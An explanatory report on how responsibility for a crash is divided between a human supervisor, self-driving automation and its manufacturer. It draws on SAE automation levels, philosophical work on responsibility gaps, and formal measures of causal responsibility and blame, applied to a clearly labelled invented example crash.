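# Dividing responsibility between a human supervisor and a self-driving vehicle

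## Supervising a vehicle that drives itself, and what responsibility means

In supervised automated driving, hardware and software steer, brake and accelerate a road vehicle while a person watches and can override them. This report calls the person the supervisor, the hardware and software the automation, and the company that designs and sells the automation, including its developers, the manufacturer. When such a vehicle hits someone, better driving by the automation or timely intervention by the supervisor might have prevented it. Dividing responsibility means working out how responsible the supervisor and the manufacturer each are for the outcome, and whether the automation itself can be responsible at all.

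Responsibility is hard to divide because drivers remain legally responsible for a car while doing less and less of the driving, as *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) describes. Drivers who only monitor the car grow less vigilant and react more slowly. People are also less willing to accept moral responsibility for an action they feel they did not cause. Manufacturers often use disclaimers to distance themselves from what the car does.

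### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers use "loop" as shorthand for a control loop, the repeating cycle in which a controller senses the state of a system and acts to change it. Driving researchers borrowed the word but used it inconsistently. Some considered drivers out of the loop as soon as they took their hands off the wheel, while others did so only when drivers stopped paying attention to the road. *The “Out-of-the-Loop” concept in automated driving* (Merat, Seppelt and colleagues, 2018) set out to fix the meaning. Its sixteen authors, who came from universities, carmakers and public bodies in Europe, North America and Japan, found at the outset that they disagreed about what the loop was. They resolved this by asking whether the driver physically controls the vehicle and whether the driver monitors the driving situation.

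- A driver in the loop does both.
- A driver on the loop has given up physical control but still monitors.
- A driver out of the loop does not monitor, with or without physical control.

By this definition, a person who texts while driving an ordinary car is out of the loop, even though they control both the steering and the pedals.

For Merat and colleagues, monitoring requires the driver to understand what is happening and how it will develop, as well as to look at the road. This includes understanding the current state of the automation, so a supervisor who watches the traffic but has not noticed that the automation has switched itself off is monitoring badly. Monitoring need not take much effort, though. Experienced drivers do much of it automatically on familiar roads and have to concentrate only when something is new or uncertain.

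The three positions are regions on a continuum. Driving consists of nested tasks on different time scales: holding speed and lane position from moment to moment, choosing manoeuvres such as lane changes over seconds or minutes, and choosing a route over minutes or hours. Automation can take over some of these tasks and leave others to the driver, or it can share a single task with the driver. George and colleagues tested two designs in a driving simulator. In one, the driver and the automation both applied force to the steering wheel all the time, so the driver corrected the car continuously. In the other, the automation steered alone until the driver turned the wheel with more than a small threshold force, and then yielded completely. The moment of intervention is easy to identify in the second design but may be impossible to identify in the first.

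"On the loop" can describe what a manufacturer intends a person to do or what the person is actually doing, and the difference matters for responsibility. For example, a supervisor who is looking at a phone is out of the loop, even though the manufacturer intended them to be on it. Merat and colleagues hold that manufacturers have a right and a duty to specify how people should use a feature, including whether they must monitor it. People may use it differently, sometimes because a manual, an advertisement or the design of the car misled them.

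### The levels of automation, and what is on sale in late 2026

SAE International, an engineering standards body, publishes the usual scale for what a manufacturer intends. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines six levels by who performs the "dynamic driving task", which covers steering, controlling speed, and noticing and responding to whatever is on the road. The last column below applies the loop definitions to the person's intended role.

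| Level | SAE's name | What the automation does while engaged | What the person does | Intended position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Nothing sustained | Drives | In the loop |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Steers, or controls speed | Does the rest and supervises | In the loop, in part |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | Steers and controls speed | Supervises and intervenes as necessary | On the loop |
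| 3 | Conditional driving automation | Drives, within set conditions | Takes over when asked or when a failure is evident | Out of the loop until then |
| 4 | High driving automation | Drives, and reaches safety unaided, within set conditions | May be a passenger | Out of the loop |
| 5 | Full driving automation | The same, wherever a human could drive | May be a passenger | Out of the loop |

The important boundary is between Levels 2 and 3. Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*, a law firm's copy of the SAE role table, says that a Level 2 driver must supervise at all times and intervene whenever safety requires it, whether or not the car has given a warning. At Level 3 the person becomes a "fallback-ready user". FAME's *DDT fallback-ready user* (2025), a glossary entry from a European project on automated driving, follows SAE in defining this as someone qualified to drive who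 is receptive to requests to intervene and to evident failures of the vehicle. A Level 3 user may look away, and so neglects no duty by missing a failure that comes without any warning or outward sign, whereas a Level 2 driver who was looking away has neglected the duty to supervise. Merat and colleagues caution that a person whom the design places out of the loop may still need to keep monitoring to be able to take over well.

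Two of SAE's conventions help in reading crash reports. First, a level belongs to the feature in use at the time, so one car can operate at several levels during a single trip. BMW's 7 Series, for example, offered a Level 3 function together with assistance systems that needed supervision. Even in Level 3, according to BMW Group's *Skupina BMW postavlja nov mejnik na področju avtomatizirane vožnje*, the driver had to be ready to resume control within a few seconds when prompted, for example at roadworks. The person in the seat therefore had different duties at different points on the same motorway. Second, a person's role is the one the design expects them to perform. In SAE International's example, a driver who stops watching the road while adaptive cruise control is on still has the role of driver and is neglecting it.

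Most driving automation that people can buy is Level 2, according to George and colleagues, and during 2026 the market moved further in that direction. Mercedes-Benz had won German approval for a Level 3 system, Drive Pilot, at the end of 2021. According to a November report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026), drivers could take their hands and eyes off the road and watch a film, and Mercedes took full responsibility for a crash, but the system worked only in congested motorway traffic, in daylight and good weather, on mapped roads. Mercedes raised the system's speed limit in Germany to 95 km/h, but conditions and geography still restricted its use, according to S&P Global (2026). The S-Class that Mercedes introduced in January 2026 no longer offers it. BMW has also left its Level 3 function out of the revised 7 Series, citing weak demand, though development continues,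 according to Padeanu (2026) in *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving*.

Mercedes replaced Drive Pilot with MB.Drive Assist Pro, which drives from starting point to destination, changes lanes, turns at junctions and responds to traffic lights. The driver must still watch the road and, 凤凰网 reports, remains responsible. In the United States, the system was due to launch in December 2026 with an early-access programme in some Californian cities, according to Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*. Reviewers call it "Level 2++", and King (2026), in *Mercedes-Benz's Point-To-Point Assisted Driving System Is Tomorrow's Co-Pilot In Training*, describes how a driver can nudge the car through awkward situations while it keeps driving. SAE recognises no such level. The chair of its committee told Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021) that "there is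 no such thing as Level 2-Plus", because in SAE's sense either the person in the seat or the automation is driving. The "++" may describe how much the car can do, but it does not reduce the supervisor's duties.

Carmakers are still developing Level 3 systems. General Motors plans an eyes-off system, first on the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ (Walford, 2026, *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*). Volkswagen is testing Level 3 in the Chinese city of Hefei and aiming for deliveries in 2027 (Lambert, 2026, *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*). For now, though, a person who buys a car that drives itself must in most cases still supervise it.

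### Two arrangements and two patterns of error

Either the human or the machine can be the supervisor. Awad and Levine (2020), who studied how people assign blame for crashes under shared control, call whoever drives the primary driver and whoever monitors and may intervene the secondary driver. In a car with Tesla's Autopilot, the machine drives and the human monitors, whereas with Toyota's Guardian the human drives and the machine can take control for an emergency manoeuvre.

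SAE's levels cover only part of this. SAE does not count automatic emergency braking as driving automation, because it acts only briefly in dangerous situations and does not change the driver's role. ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), the international counterpart of the SAE document, notes that cars at any level may have such features. A Level 2 car can therefore have both arrangements at once, with a person supervising the automation that drives and an emergency system monitoring the road as a backup to both.

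When a car has two drivers, their interaction can lead to a crash in two ways. In a missed intervention, the primary driver errs and the secondary driver fails to correct the error. In a bad intervention, the primary driver is right but the secondary driver overrides it. Awad and Levine used simplified versions of both. In their missed interventions, the primary driver keeps the car on a course that will kill a pedestrian and the secondary driver does not swerve. In their bad interventions, the primary driver is on a course that will spare the pedestrian, but the secondary driver swerves into the pedestrian's path. The secondary driver can also leave a correct course alone or correct an error, but investigators seldom see these cases because they produce no crash. A fair judgement of any supervisor still depends on how often they occur.

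A bad intervention contains one error, made by the secondary driver. Awad and Levine count two errors in a missed intervention, one by each driver. The writer of an invented story can stipulate that the secondary driver should have acted, but on a real road this has to be shown. It would be odd to call a failure to intervene a mistake if the supervisor had only half a second to respond.

Silent failures, in which the automation gives no warning, are the hardest for a human supervisor to catch. George and colleagues reproduced this kind of failure in their simulator with 24 participants. The car overtook slower traffic on a two-lane road at 50 km/h, and in every automated trial it followed a path that would end in a collision with a motorcyclist, as if its sensors had missed the motorcycle. No alarm sounded, and only the participant's steering could prevent the collision. The researchers had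 told participants that the system was still in development and that they needed to intervene when it behaved unsafely, a more candid warning than a car buyer is likely to get.

### Four senses of "responsible"

Saying that a supervisor was responsible for a crash can mean at least four things. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), moral responsibility overlaps in ordinary use with liability, blameworthiness, role responsibility and causality. An invented example without automation helps to distinguish them. A courier drives a van carefully, within the speed limit. The day before, a mechanic carelessly fitted a brake hose. The hose bursts, and the van fails to stop and injures a cyclist.

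Causal responsibility is the extent to which an agent's act or omission made a difference to the outcome. The courier and the mechanic both have some, because the van would not have hit the cyclist if either the courier had stayed at home or the mechanic had fitted the hose properly.

Role responsibility consists of the duties that come with a position. The courier had a duty to watch the road and control the van, and did so as far as the brakes allowed. The mechanic had a duty to fit the hose properly but failed to do so. Both would have had these duties even if nothing had gone wrong.

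Blameworthiness means deserving moral criticism for an outcome. The mechanic deserves it, but the courier does not, because the courier had no way of knowing about the hose.

Liability is a legal duty to pay or be punished for an outcome. Suppose a company owns the van, and local law makes a vehicle's owner compensate anyone the vehicle injures, whoever was at fault. The company then has to pay, even though no one in its office did anything wrong.

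So the company is liable without being blameworthy, and the courier is causally responsible without being either blameworthy or, under this law, liable. Changing the story separates these senses of responsibility in other ways. If the courier had been reading a text message when the hose burst, but the van was already too close to the cyclist for steering to help, reading the message would have broken a duty but made no difference to the injury. If a passenger had seen brake fluid dripping before the journey and said nothing, the silence would have made a difference, and most people would blame the passenger. Yet in many places the law doesn't require passengers to speak up.

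A person can be responsible in one sense but not another because each sense has a different test. Causal responsibility depends on how the outcome compares with what would otherwise have happened. Role responsibility depends on the person's position and who had the authority to define it. For blame, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three conditions that most accounts share: the person had a causal connection to the outcome and some control over it; knew the possible consequences, or could at least consider them; and was free to act otherwise. Liability depends on the rule a legislature or court has adopted, which may serve a purpose other than tracking fault, such as ensuring that victims are compensated.

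Under SAE's definitions, saying that the driver "remains responsible" for a Level 2 car describes the driver's role. SAE's document is a voluntary engineering standard, so it cannot make a driver liable, let alone blameworthy. A statute might attach liability to the role, and a moral argument might attach blame to neglecting it, but each of those steps needs its own support. Causal responsibility is a separate matter. An automated system that fails to brake has clearly affected what happened, whether or not it makes sense to say that a machine has duties.

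### The worked crash

The facts of real crashes are often uncertain. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News* for October, could report only that a Tesla was reportedly in its Full Self-Driving mode when it struck and killed a pedestrian on a Californian highway. Principles for dividing responsibility are easier to compare when the facts are fixed, so the following case, the worked crash, is invented, including all its numbers.

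A Level 2 car travels at 20 m/s, which is 72 km/h. A pedestrian becomes visible in its path, 100 m ahead. At a steady speed the car will cover that distance in 100 ÷ 20 = 5 seconds. Full braking slows it by 8 m/s every second, and the distance it needs to stop is the square of its speed divided by twice the deceleration:

20² ÷ (2 × 8) = 25 m

Braking must therefore begin before the car has travelled 75 m, which means within 75 ÷ 20 = 3.75 seconds of the pedestrian coming into view. This calculation assumes that the brakes take full effect at once, nobody steers around the pedestrian, and the pedestrian stays in the car's path.

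In those 3.75 seconds, before the brakes take hold, the supervisor has to notice the pedestrian, realise that the car is not going to brake, decide to act, and move a foot to the pedal. Whether people can do this in time is a question for takeover research. Braking that began after 4.25 seconds, with 15 m left, would still slow the car from 20 m/s to about 12.6 m/s by the time it reached the pedestrian. The worked crash leaves such cases out, so a supervisor "catches" a failure only by braking in time to avoid the collision.

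The automation brakes in time in 99 of every 100 encounters like this one. That figure includes the work of any emergency braking system fitted to the car. In the remaining encounter it fails silently. Supervisors who are watching the road catch 70% of silent failures, and supervisors who are looking away catch 20%, perhaps because they glance up in time. Over 10,000 encounters of each kind, the invented rates give these results:

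| | Supervisor watching the road | Supervisor looking away |
|---|---|---|
| Automation brakes in time | 9,900 | 9,900 |
| Automation fails silently | 100 | 100 |
| Supervisor catches the failure | 70 | 20 |
| Car hits the pedestrian | 30 | 80 |

In this encounter the automation failed silently. The supervisor was looking at a phone and did not brake, and the pedestrian died.

In the terms set out above, the machine was the primary driver, the human was the secondary driver, and the crash was a missed intervention. The supervisor was supposed to be on the loop but was out of it. A Level 2 driver has a duty to watch, and this one did not, which settles one point about role responsibility. Causal responsibility remains open because the catch rates describe large numbers of encounters. We cannot tell from them whether this supervisor, if watching the road, would have been among the 70 who brake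 in time or the 30 who do not. We also lack facts about the manufacturer that could affect the division: what it told buyers about the one failure in a hundred, whether the car checked where the supervisor was looking, and what a better design would have cost.

In a variant of the case, the automation is steering the car safely past the pedestrian when the supervisor wrongly grabs the wheel and turns the car into the pedestrian's path.

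## Deciding who can bear a share of responsibility

Dividing responsibility for the crash in the worked example between the car and the supervisor works only if a machine can be responsible in the relevant sense. If it cannot, some person or company has to answer for the car's share, and we need to know which one.

The dispute is about blameworthiness, not about whether the automation helped to cause the death.

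### Testing the automation against the usual conditions

Most accounts of blame require a causal connection, control and knowledge. Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, includes a fourth condition, that the agent must be of a kind that can be morally responsible at all. The automation in the crash in the worked example meets the causal condition, but it is harder to establish whether it meets the other three.

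The automation controls the car in the engineering sense, but this may not be enough for it to bear responsibility. In *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, Lauwaert and Oimann distinguish two meanings of autonomy. A system is autonomous in a negative sense if it can function without human intervention. An agent is autonomous in a positive sense if it can weigh considerations against each other and decide on that basis, and only this kind of autonomy matters for moral responsibility. Driving software trades some risks off against others, such as braking needlessly against braking too late, but it is doubtful that this amounts to weighing considerations, since people chose the goals the software serves.

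A vehicle's sensors may supply more information about the road than a driver has, but detecting that something is in the way is different from knowing that it would be wrong to hit it. Parks (2025), in *A Philosophical Account of Shared Autonomy and Moral Agency in Human–AI Teams*, points out that a child and a rolling bin may both register simply as "dynamic obstacles". In 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, although its software had detected her six seconds before impact.

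The remaining condition concerns the capacity to answer for one's conduct. Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, grades agents by what they can do:

- A basic agent pursues goals in response to its surroundings, like a robot that searches a room for objects of a certain shape and puts them in a bucket.
- A principled agent also keeps to rules while pursuing its goals.
- A supervised agent does so under an authority that can stop it or take over.
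- A responsible agent can understand criticism of its conduct, and can defend what it did or change its ways in reply.

Nyholm counts a self-driving car as a supervised agent because it heads for a destination, obeys traffic rules and defers to its driver or its engineers. It is not a responsible agent, because it cannot discuss the reasons for its actions. It resembles a small child, who can follow a parent's rules but cannot yet argue about them.

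A manufacturer could now use a language model to build a car that fluently justifies its driving after a crash. To meet Nyholm's condition, the reasons given would also have to be the ones that governed the driving, and criticism would have to change the car's conduct by persuading it, without engineers retraining it.

Lauwaert and Oimann add that a responsible agent must be able to be affected, physically or mentally, by other people's reactions. Otherwise there is no point in blaming it. This capacity isn't enough, since a dog feels pain and pleasure but nobody holds it morally responsible for knocking over a vase with its tail. Current machines lack even this capacity, so Lauwaert and Oimann think it absurd to hold them responsible. They don't rule out responsibility for future machines, because if a scientist gradually replaced a person's nerve cells with microchips that did the same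 work, it would be rash to insist that nothing made of chips could feel pain. Porter also thinks that future machines could bear a marginal share of responsibility if they came to act out of genuine regard for others.

### The responsibility gap and the retribution gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argued that if the automation cannot be responsible, perhaps nobody is. His argument starts from ordinary machines. By specifying how a machine will behave, the manufacturer passes control to the operator, who can then predict what it will do. Someone who burns down the house while using a candle normally is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because people do not expect candles to explode.

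Machines that learn disrupt this arrangement. Matthias imagines lift software that keeps adapting to the traffic in an office tower and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, causing a large financial loss. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the software had changed its own parameters since installation, and nobody in the building had chosen to strand the executive. The failure need not be a defect, since a system that learns by trial and error must make errors. Matthias concludes that society can either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a growing class of harms over which nobody had enough control to be justly held responsible. This problem is called the responsibility gap, and some later writers call this form of it the culpability gap.

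The crash in the example fits the argument less well. Matthias stresses that engineers can test a neural network but cannot inspect it to find out what it has and has not learned. They may therefore be unable to predict which encounter will go wrong. But a failure in one encounter out of a hundred is frequent enough to show up in testing, so the manufacturer could have foreseen crashes of this kind, even if not this particular one.

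Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, made a similar argument about weapons, using the example of an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. In Sparrow's view, an autonomous agent's actions come from its own ends, and to that extent nobody else is responsible for them. The more autonomous the weapon is, the weaker the case for holding its designers or the commander who sent it responsible. Punishing the weapon makes no sense either, because it cannot suffer. A just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, so Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be wrong.

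Sparrow accepts that requiring a human to approve every use of lethal force would avoid the problem for a time. Supervised driving is a weaker safeguard because a Level 2 car keeps driving unless someone intervenes, whereas such a weapon would not fire without approval.

According to the legal scholar John Danaher, as Nyholm summarises him, people generally want to find an individual to punish when an agent harms someone. A robot is not fit for punishment, and perhaps no human is fully responsible for what it did. Danaher calls this a retribution gap, and compensation may not close it. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin, for example, propose that all users of automated cars share responsibility through a tax or compulsory insurance. They reason that every user imposes the same risk and only bad luck determines whose car hits somebody. Such a scheme could pay the victim's family, but Nyholm expects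 that many people would find it insufficient. However, a wish to punish does not show that anyone deserves punishment, so a retribution gap can exist even where nobody has escaped blame they deserve.

Lauwaert and Oimann reject the assumption that responsibility requires control at the moment of harm. They describe a driver with epilepsy who knows the risk of a seizure, drives anyway, loses control and seriously injures a cyclist. Most people would hold this driver responsible because they knowingly took the risk. Lauwaert and Oimann say the same of someone who uses a self-driving car knowing that such cars can hit people. They accept that a gap in responsibility may remain where nobody could have foreseen the harm.

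Blame for knowingly taking a risk needs a limit, because every motorist knowingly takes some risk of hitting someone, and we do not blame careful motorists for bad luck. Porter sets a limit by distinguishing harm that is attributable to a person from harm that the person is to blame for. In one of Porter's examples, a child runs into the road and a self-driving car asks its user to take over, but gives her too little time. The child's injury is attributable to everyone who delegated the driving to the car, including the user and the people who designed and approved it. They are to blame if they were negligent, or if the purpose of using the car did not justify the risk.

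### Nyholm, de Jong and Köhler on the people behind the car

Nyholm also argues that the unpredictability of self-driving cars does not create a responsibility gap. Someone who knowingly uses a dangerous device run by a randomising algorithm is not excused because the device was unpredictable. Unpredictability could create a gap only if the machine acted independently of people, and Nyholm denies that self-driving cars do.

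Nyholm's argument relies on a comparison with children. A child who plays with toys while a parent watches is acting alone, but a child who rakes leaves at a parent's request and under the parent's supervision is acting together with the parent, even if the child does most of the work. Nyholm likens the car to the second child because its user chooses the destination, designers and lawmakers set its safety standards, and people can stop it or change it.

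Doing most of the work does not make a collaborator responsible. If an adult plans a bank robbery and supervises a child who carries the gun, we hold the adult responsible. Nyholm likewise assigns responsibility to the humans who initiate, supervise and manage what a car does. They may be the driver or the car's maker. After a Google test car hit a bus in 2016, Google said "We clearly bear some responsibility". When a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck later that year, killing the man in the Tesla, the company said that its customer was "always in control and responsible". Nyholm finds Tesla's position reasonable where the driver is actively supervising, and Google's where the maker monitors and updates the car.

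A privately owned car can have both a supervising driver and a company that updates it. Nyholm suggests asking who supervises the car, who can stop it or take over, whose preferences its driving style follows, who is better placed to observe it, and who understands how it works. Nyholm does not settle how to divide responsibility between the driver and the company. In the example crash, the supervisor was supposed to supervise and could have taken over. The manufacturer shaped the driving style and understands the system. The supervisor was better placed to observe this encounter, while the manufacturer was better placed to observe the pattern over thousands of encounters.

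Roos de Jong's reply to Nyholm starts from the problem that the answers can point to different people, and the list doesn't specify how much weight each answer should get. The car collaborates with its driver and, separately, with the company, but the driver and the company do not collaborate with each other in a way that makes them jointly responsible. Several outside suppliers may also have written parts of the software. Even if investigators identify everyone, their small shares of blame may not add up to an amount that matches the harm. De Jong concludes that responsibility gaps and retribution gaps both remain.

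That conclusion seems too strong for responsibility gaps. Lauwaert and Oimann distinguish a gap, in which nobody is responsible, from the problem of many hands, in which several people are responsible but it is hard to tell how responsible each one is. Their example is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. One crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, someone else had not checked them, and the designers had fitted no lights in the captain's cabin. De Jong shows that naming the people involved does not determine each person's share of the responsibility, but there are still several people here who could bear a share.

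Sebastian Köhler agrees with Nyholm that cars are supervised agents but denies that they collaborate with anyone. Acting together requires a shared intention, which two people who walk side by side by coincidence lack. On the philosopher Michael Bratman's account, which Köhler considers the most favourable to Nyholm, people share an intention to do something when each intends that *they* do it, their plans fit together, and both know this. A car does not need such an intention to do its job. It can simply aim at an address while the passenger uses it to get home. Adding a chain of command does not make this a collaboration, because acting together under someone's authority still requires a shared intention.

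Köhler therefore treats the car as an instrument, like a working dog. A trainer who sells a guard dog must train it adequately and warn the buyer of its dangers, and the buyer must take care that it does not attack bystanders. People who design and use automation have similar duties. If nobody can predict what a dangerous system will do, deploying it is reckless. If the system is reliable but some risk remains, responsibility depends on the size of the risk and on whether everyone took due care. If everyone did and the risk was acceptable, Köhler calls the harm an accident and considers it proper that nobody is responsible for it.

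Köhler's account answers part of de Jong's objection. The manufacturer and the supervisor do not have to be a team, because each has its own duties. The account also fits the example crash better than Nyholm's picture of an active supervisor, since the supervisor in the example was looking at a phone. But Köhler does not say how to compare one party's breach of duty with another's, so the fair size of each share remains unsettled.

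### Giving the machine a share

Some philosophers think that artificial agents could bear part of the responsibility. Anna Strasser begins with how we divide responsibility between people. We hold adults more responsible than children partly because adults can better foresee what will happen and have more ways to intervene. We also assign responsibility by social relationship, so a parent or teacher bears more from the outset. Ability and social relationship can conflict when a machine is involved. Suppose an assistance system replaced the instructor in a driving lesson, and could foresee danger and intervene better than the learner. The system would bear more responsibility than the learner if we judged by ability, as a human instructor would. But existing social relationships treat every machine as a tool, so the system would bear none if we judged by those.

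Strasser's conclusion assumes that some machines can have a minimal form of moral agency, and it would require society to revise those relationships. Strasser also admits that nobody knows what it would mean to punish a machine, and suggests liability insurance for machines as a stopgap. Insurance can cover the damage, but it doesn't show that the machine deserves blame.

Dodig-Crnkovic, Basti and Holstein (2024), in *Delegating Responsibilities to Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, avoid that problem by redefining responsibility. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, they treat it as a role that society assigns to encourage good behaviour, and they drop guilt and punishment as irrelevant to machines. In their account, the automation is responsible for carrying out its task ethically, and humans are responsible for designing, overseeing and updating it.

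One objection to assigning responsibility to the automation is that it lets manufacturers avoid some of their own. In a hypothetical crash, an inquiry might assign 40% of the responsibility to the automation, 30% to the manufacturer and 30% to the supervisor. The automation cannot pay compensation or apologise, so nobody would answer for its 40%. Manufacturers would therefore have an incentive to describe their products as highly autonomous. Matthias told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the responsibility gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

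Dodig-Crnkovic and colleagues reply that delegating a task does not absolve the people who delegate it, and that ultimate responsibility stays with the humans who create, deploy and regulate the system. This position holds only if the machine's share is not subtracted from theirs. The 40% would then indicate which part of the system failed, and someone would still have to answer for the whole failure.

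Parks argues that action may be distributed across people and machines, but a person or an institution must answer for every action that affects someone's life. Answering includes giving reasons, apologising and making amends. Parks therefore wants cars to log their decisions, so that regulators and victims can reconstruct a crash. The law could still make a machine liable without blaming it, and *From coder to creator* (Matthias, 2009) proposes criteria for such purely legal responsibility. A legislature that made machines liable would still have to decide who funds the payments.

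### Whose name goes beside the car's share

In the example crash, the supervisor is already listed as responsible for failing to watch the road. The views differ on who is responsible for the automation's failure to brake.

| View | Name beside "the car's share" |
|---|---|
| Responsibility gap | Nobody, if no one could have predicted or controlled the failure |
| Tracing harm to the choice to delegate | The manufacturer, for releasing the car, and the supervisor, for engaging the automation |
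| Human–machine collaboration | The manufacturer, as maker and updater, and the supervisor, as overseer |
| Use of an instrument | The manufacturer, if it tested too little or warned too weakly; if everyone took due care, nobody |
| Responsibility as a shared social role | The automation for the task, with the humans behind it ultimately responsible |
| Distributed action, human answerability | A person or institution able to explain and make amends |

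The manufacturer is the most defensible choice to bear the vehicle's share of responsibility. It could measure the failure rate, decide whether the rate was acceptable and change the software, and as a company it can give reasons and pay compensation. Assigning part of this share to the supervisor as well risks counting the same fault twice, because the automation was meant to be used and the supervisor's fault was failing to watch while using it.

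If the manufacturer clearly warned buyers that the automation misses one pedestrian in a hundred, then by Matthias's reasoning about manuals, the failure would be part of the car's specified behaviour and responsibility would pass to the person who used the car. That holds only if the warning gave the supervisor real control. A driver who knows the failure rate still has only 3.75 seconds to notice a silent failure and brake.

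In the variant, the automation is driving correctly when the supervisor grabs the wheel and steers into the pedestrian's path, so there is no failure to brake to assign responsibility for. Under Strasser's test of ability, the car might still bear some responsibility if it could predict the collision and resist the steering but yielded, although the manufacturer decided when it should yield.

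## Measuring what each contributed to the crash

If the manufacturer is responsible for the automation's failure to brake, and the supervisor for not watching the road, the size of each share still has to be decided. A natural starting point is causal responsibility, or how much difference each failure made to the pedestrian's death. Computer scientists and engineers have proposed several formulas for measuring this, and they give very different results for the example crash.

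Measures of causal responsibility differ partly because some are retrospective and others are prospective. Retrospective responsibility concerns a single past event in which we know what everyone did. Prospective responsibility is the average difference that a party will make over many future events. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* gives an example in which the two differ. A farmer sprays a field with insecticide, which raises a neighbour's chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%. A cold costs the neighbour $300 in discomfort and lost work. Before anyone falls ill, the spraying adds 10% of $300, or $30, to the neighbour's expected cost. Once the neighbour has a cold, there is a one in three chance that the spraying made the difference, so it accounts for $100 of the damage. A designer comparing two systems needs the prospective figure, while a court judging one accident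 needs the retrospective one.

### Counting the changes that would make an action decisive

Under the usual test, an action caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. The test fails when more actions contributed to an outcome than were needed to produce it. Chockler and Halpern give the example of a candidate who wins an election 11–0. The votes elected the candidate, but changing any one of them would not have changed the result. They therefore measure how far each action was from making a difference.

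The calculation starts from a model of the case, which consists of variables, such as how each person voted, and equations for how the variables affect one another. The analyst then looks for the smallest number of other facts, N, that would have to be different for the action to become decisive. These changes must leave the outcome as it was for as long as the action itself stands. The action's degree of responsibility is

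1 ÷ (N + 1)

and an action that no such changes would make decisive scores 0. In the 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch sides, making the result 6–5, before one more vote could change the winner. N is 5, so each voter scores 1/6. If the real result had been 6–5, N would be 0 and each of the six winning voters would score 1.

A simple model of the example crash has three variables: whether the automation brakes in time, whether the supervisor brakes in time, and whether the pedestrian dies. The pedestrian dies only if neither brakes in time. Neither did, and either one could have saved the pedestrian by braking in time. N is therefore 0 for both the automation and the supervisor, and each scores 1.

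The two scores add up to 2, so they are not shares of a single total. Chockler and Halpern explain why with an example in which two people throw rocks at a bottle and both rocks hit it at the same moment. If one rock is enough to break the bottle, each thrower scores 1/2. If breaking it takes both rocks, each scores 1. A missed intervention resembles the second case, because the death required both failures. A crash would resemble the first case if the automation steered towards the pedestrian and the startled supervisor turned the wheel the same way, with either movement enough to kill, and each would then score 1/2.

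Dividing each score by their total would give shares that depend on whom the model includes. With the current two scores, the split is 50:50. The pedestrian would also have survived by staying at home, so the decision to go out scores 1 too, and adding it to the model would reduce each share to a third.

Chockler and Halpern mention a more principled way to calculate shares, the Shapley value from game theory, which averages what each party adds over every order in which the parties could join. In the worked crash, whichever failure comes second completes the conditions for the death. Each party's failure comes second in one of the two possible orders, so each party gets 1/2. These shares do add up to 1, but any two failures that were both necessary would be given equal shares, even if one was gross carelessness and the other an understandable slip.

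The measure is more informative about the bad-intervention variant, in which the automation was steering safely past the pedestrian when the supervisor turned the wheel. The supervisor's action scores 1, and the automation's steering scores 0 because no other path it could have taken would have helped while the supervisor was overriding it. This assumes that the car always yields to the person at the wheel. If the model includes a variable for whether the car yields, yielding also scores 1, and the manufacturer's role must be considered again.

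The choice of variables affects the scores for the original crash too. The supervisor's score of 1 is for failing to brake. Looking at the phone is a different action, and it made a difference only if this supervisor would have braked in time while watching the road, which is uncertain given the catch rates.

### Taking beliefs into account

Degree of responsibility is calculated from all the facts, including those nobody knew at the time. Chockler and Halpern therefore also define degree of blame, which is the expected degree of responsibility of an agent's action, given what the agent believed beforehand. In their example, only one of the ten marksmen in a firing squad has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death and the other nine have 0. Because none of them knew who had the live bullets,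 each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

Suppose the supervisor in the worked crash was 99% sure that the car would brake. If it had braked, the supervisor's failure to do so would have caused nothing, so the degree of responsibility would have been 0. If it had not, the degree would have been 1. The degree of blame is therefore

0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01

This seems to clear the supervisor almost completely, but there are two problems with reading it that way.

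One problem with the formula is that it leaves out the stakes. A supervisor who sees a pedestrian ahead and is 99% sure that the car will stop still accepts a one in a hundred chance of a death, which they could remove with almost no effort by braking. Most people would consider that reckless. Chockler and Halpern deliberately exclude intentions and alternative actions from their definitions, and they accept that a moral judgement requires both.

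The other problem is whose beliefs to use. Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor who gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure, and the patient dies. Based on the doctor's actual beliefs, the degree of blame is 0. But a lawyer could argue that the danger was well documented and that the doctor should have checked the patient's blood pressure. Based on the beliefs the doctor would then have had, the degree of blame is high. Similarly, a supervisor watching the road would have seen the pedestrian and noticed after a second or two that the car was not slowing. If that had reduced their confidence in the car to, say, 20%, the degree of blame for not braking would be 0.8. The formula is the same, but the answer rises from 0.01 to 0.8 if we decide that the supervisor ought to have been looking.

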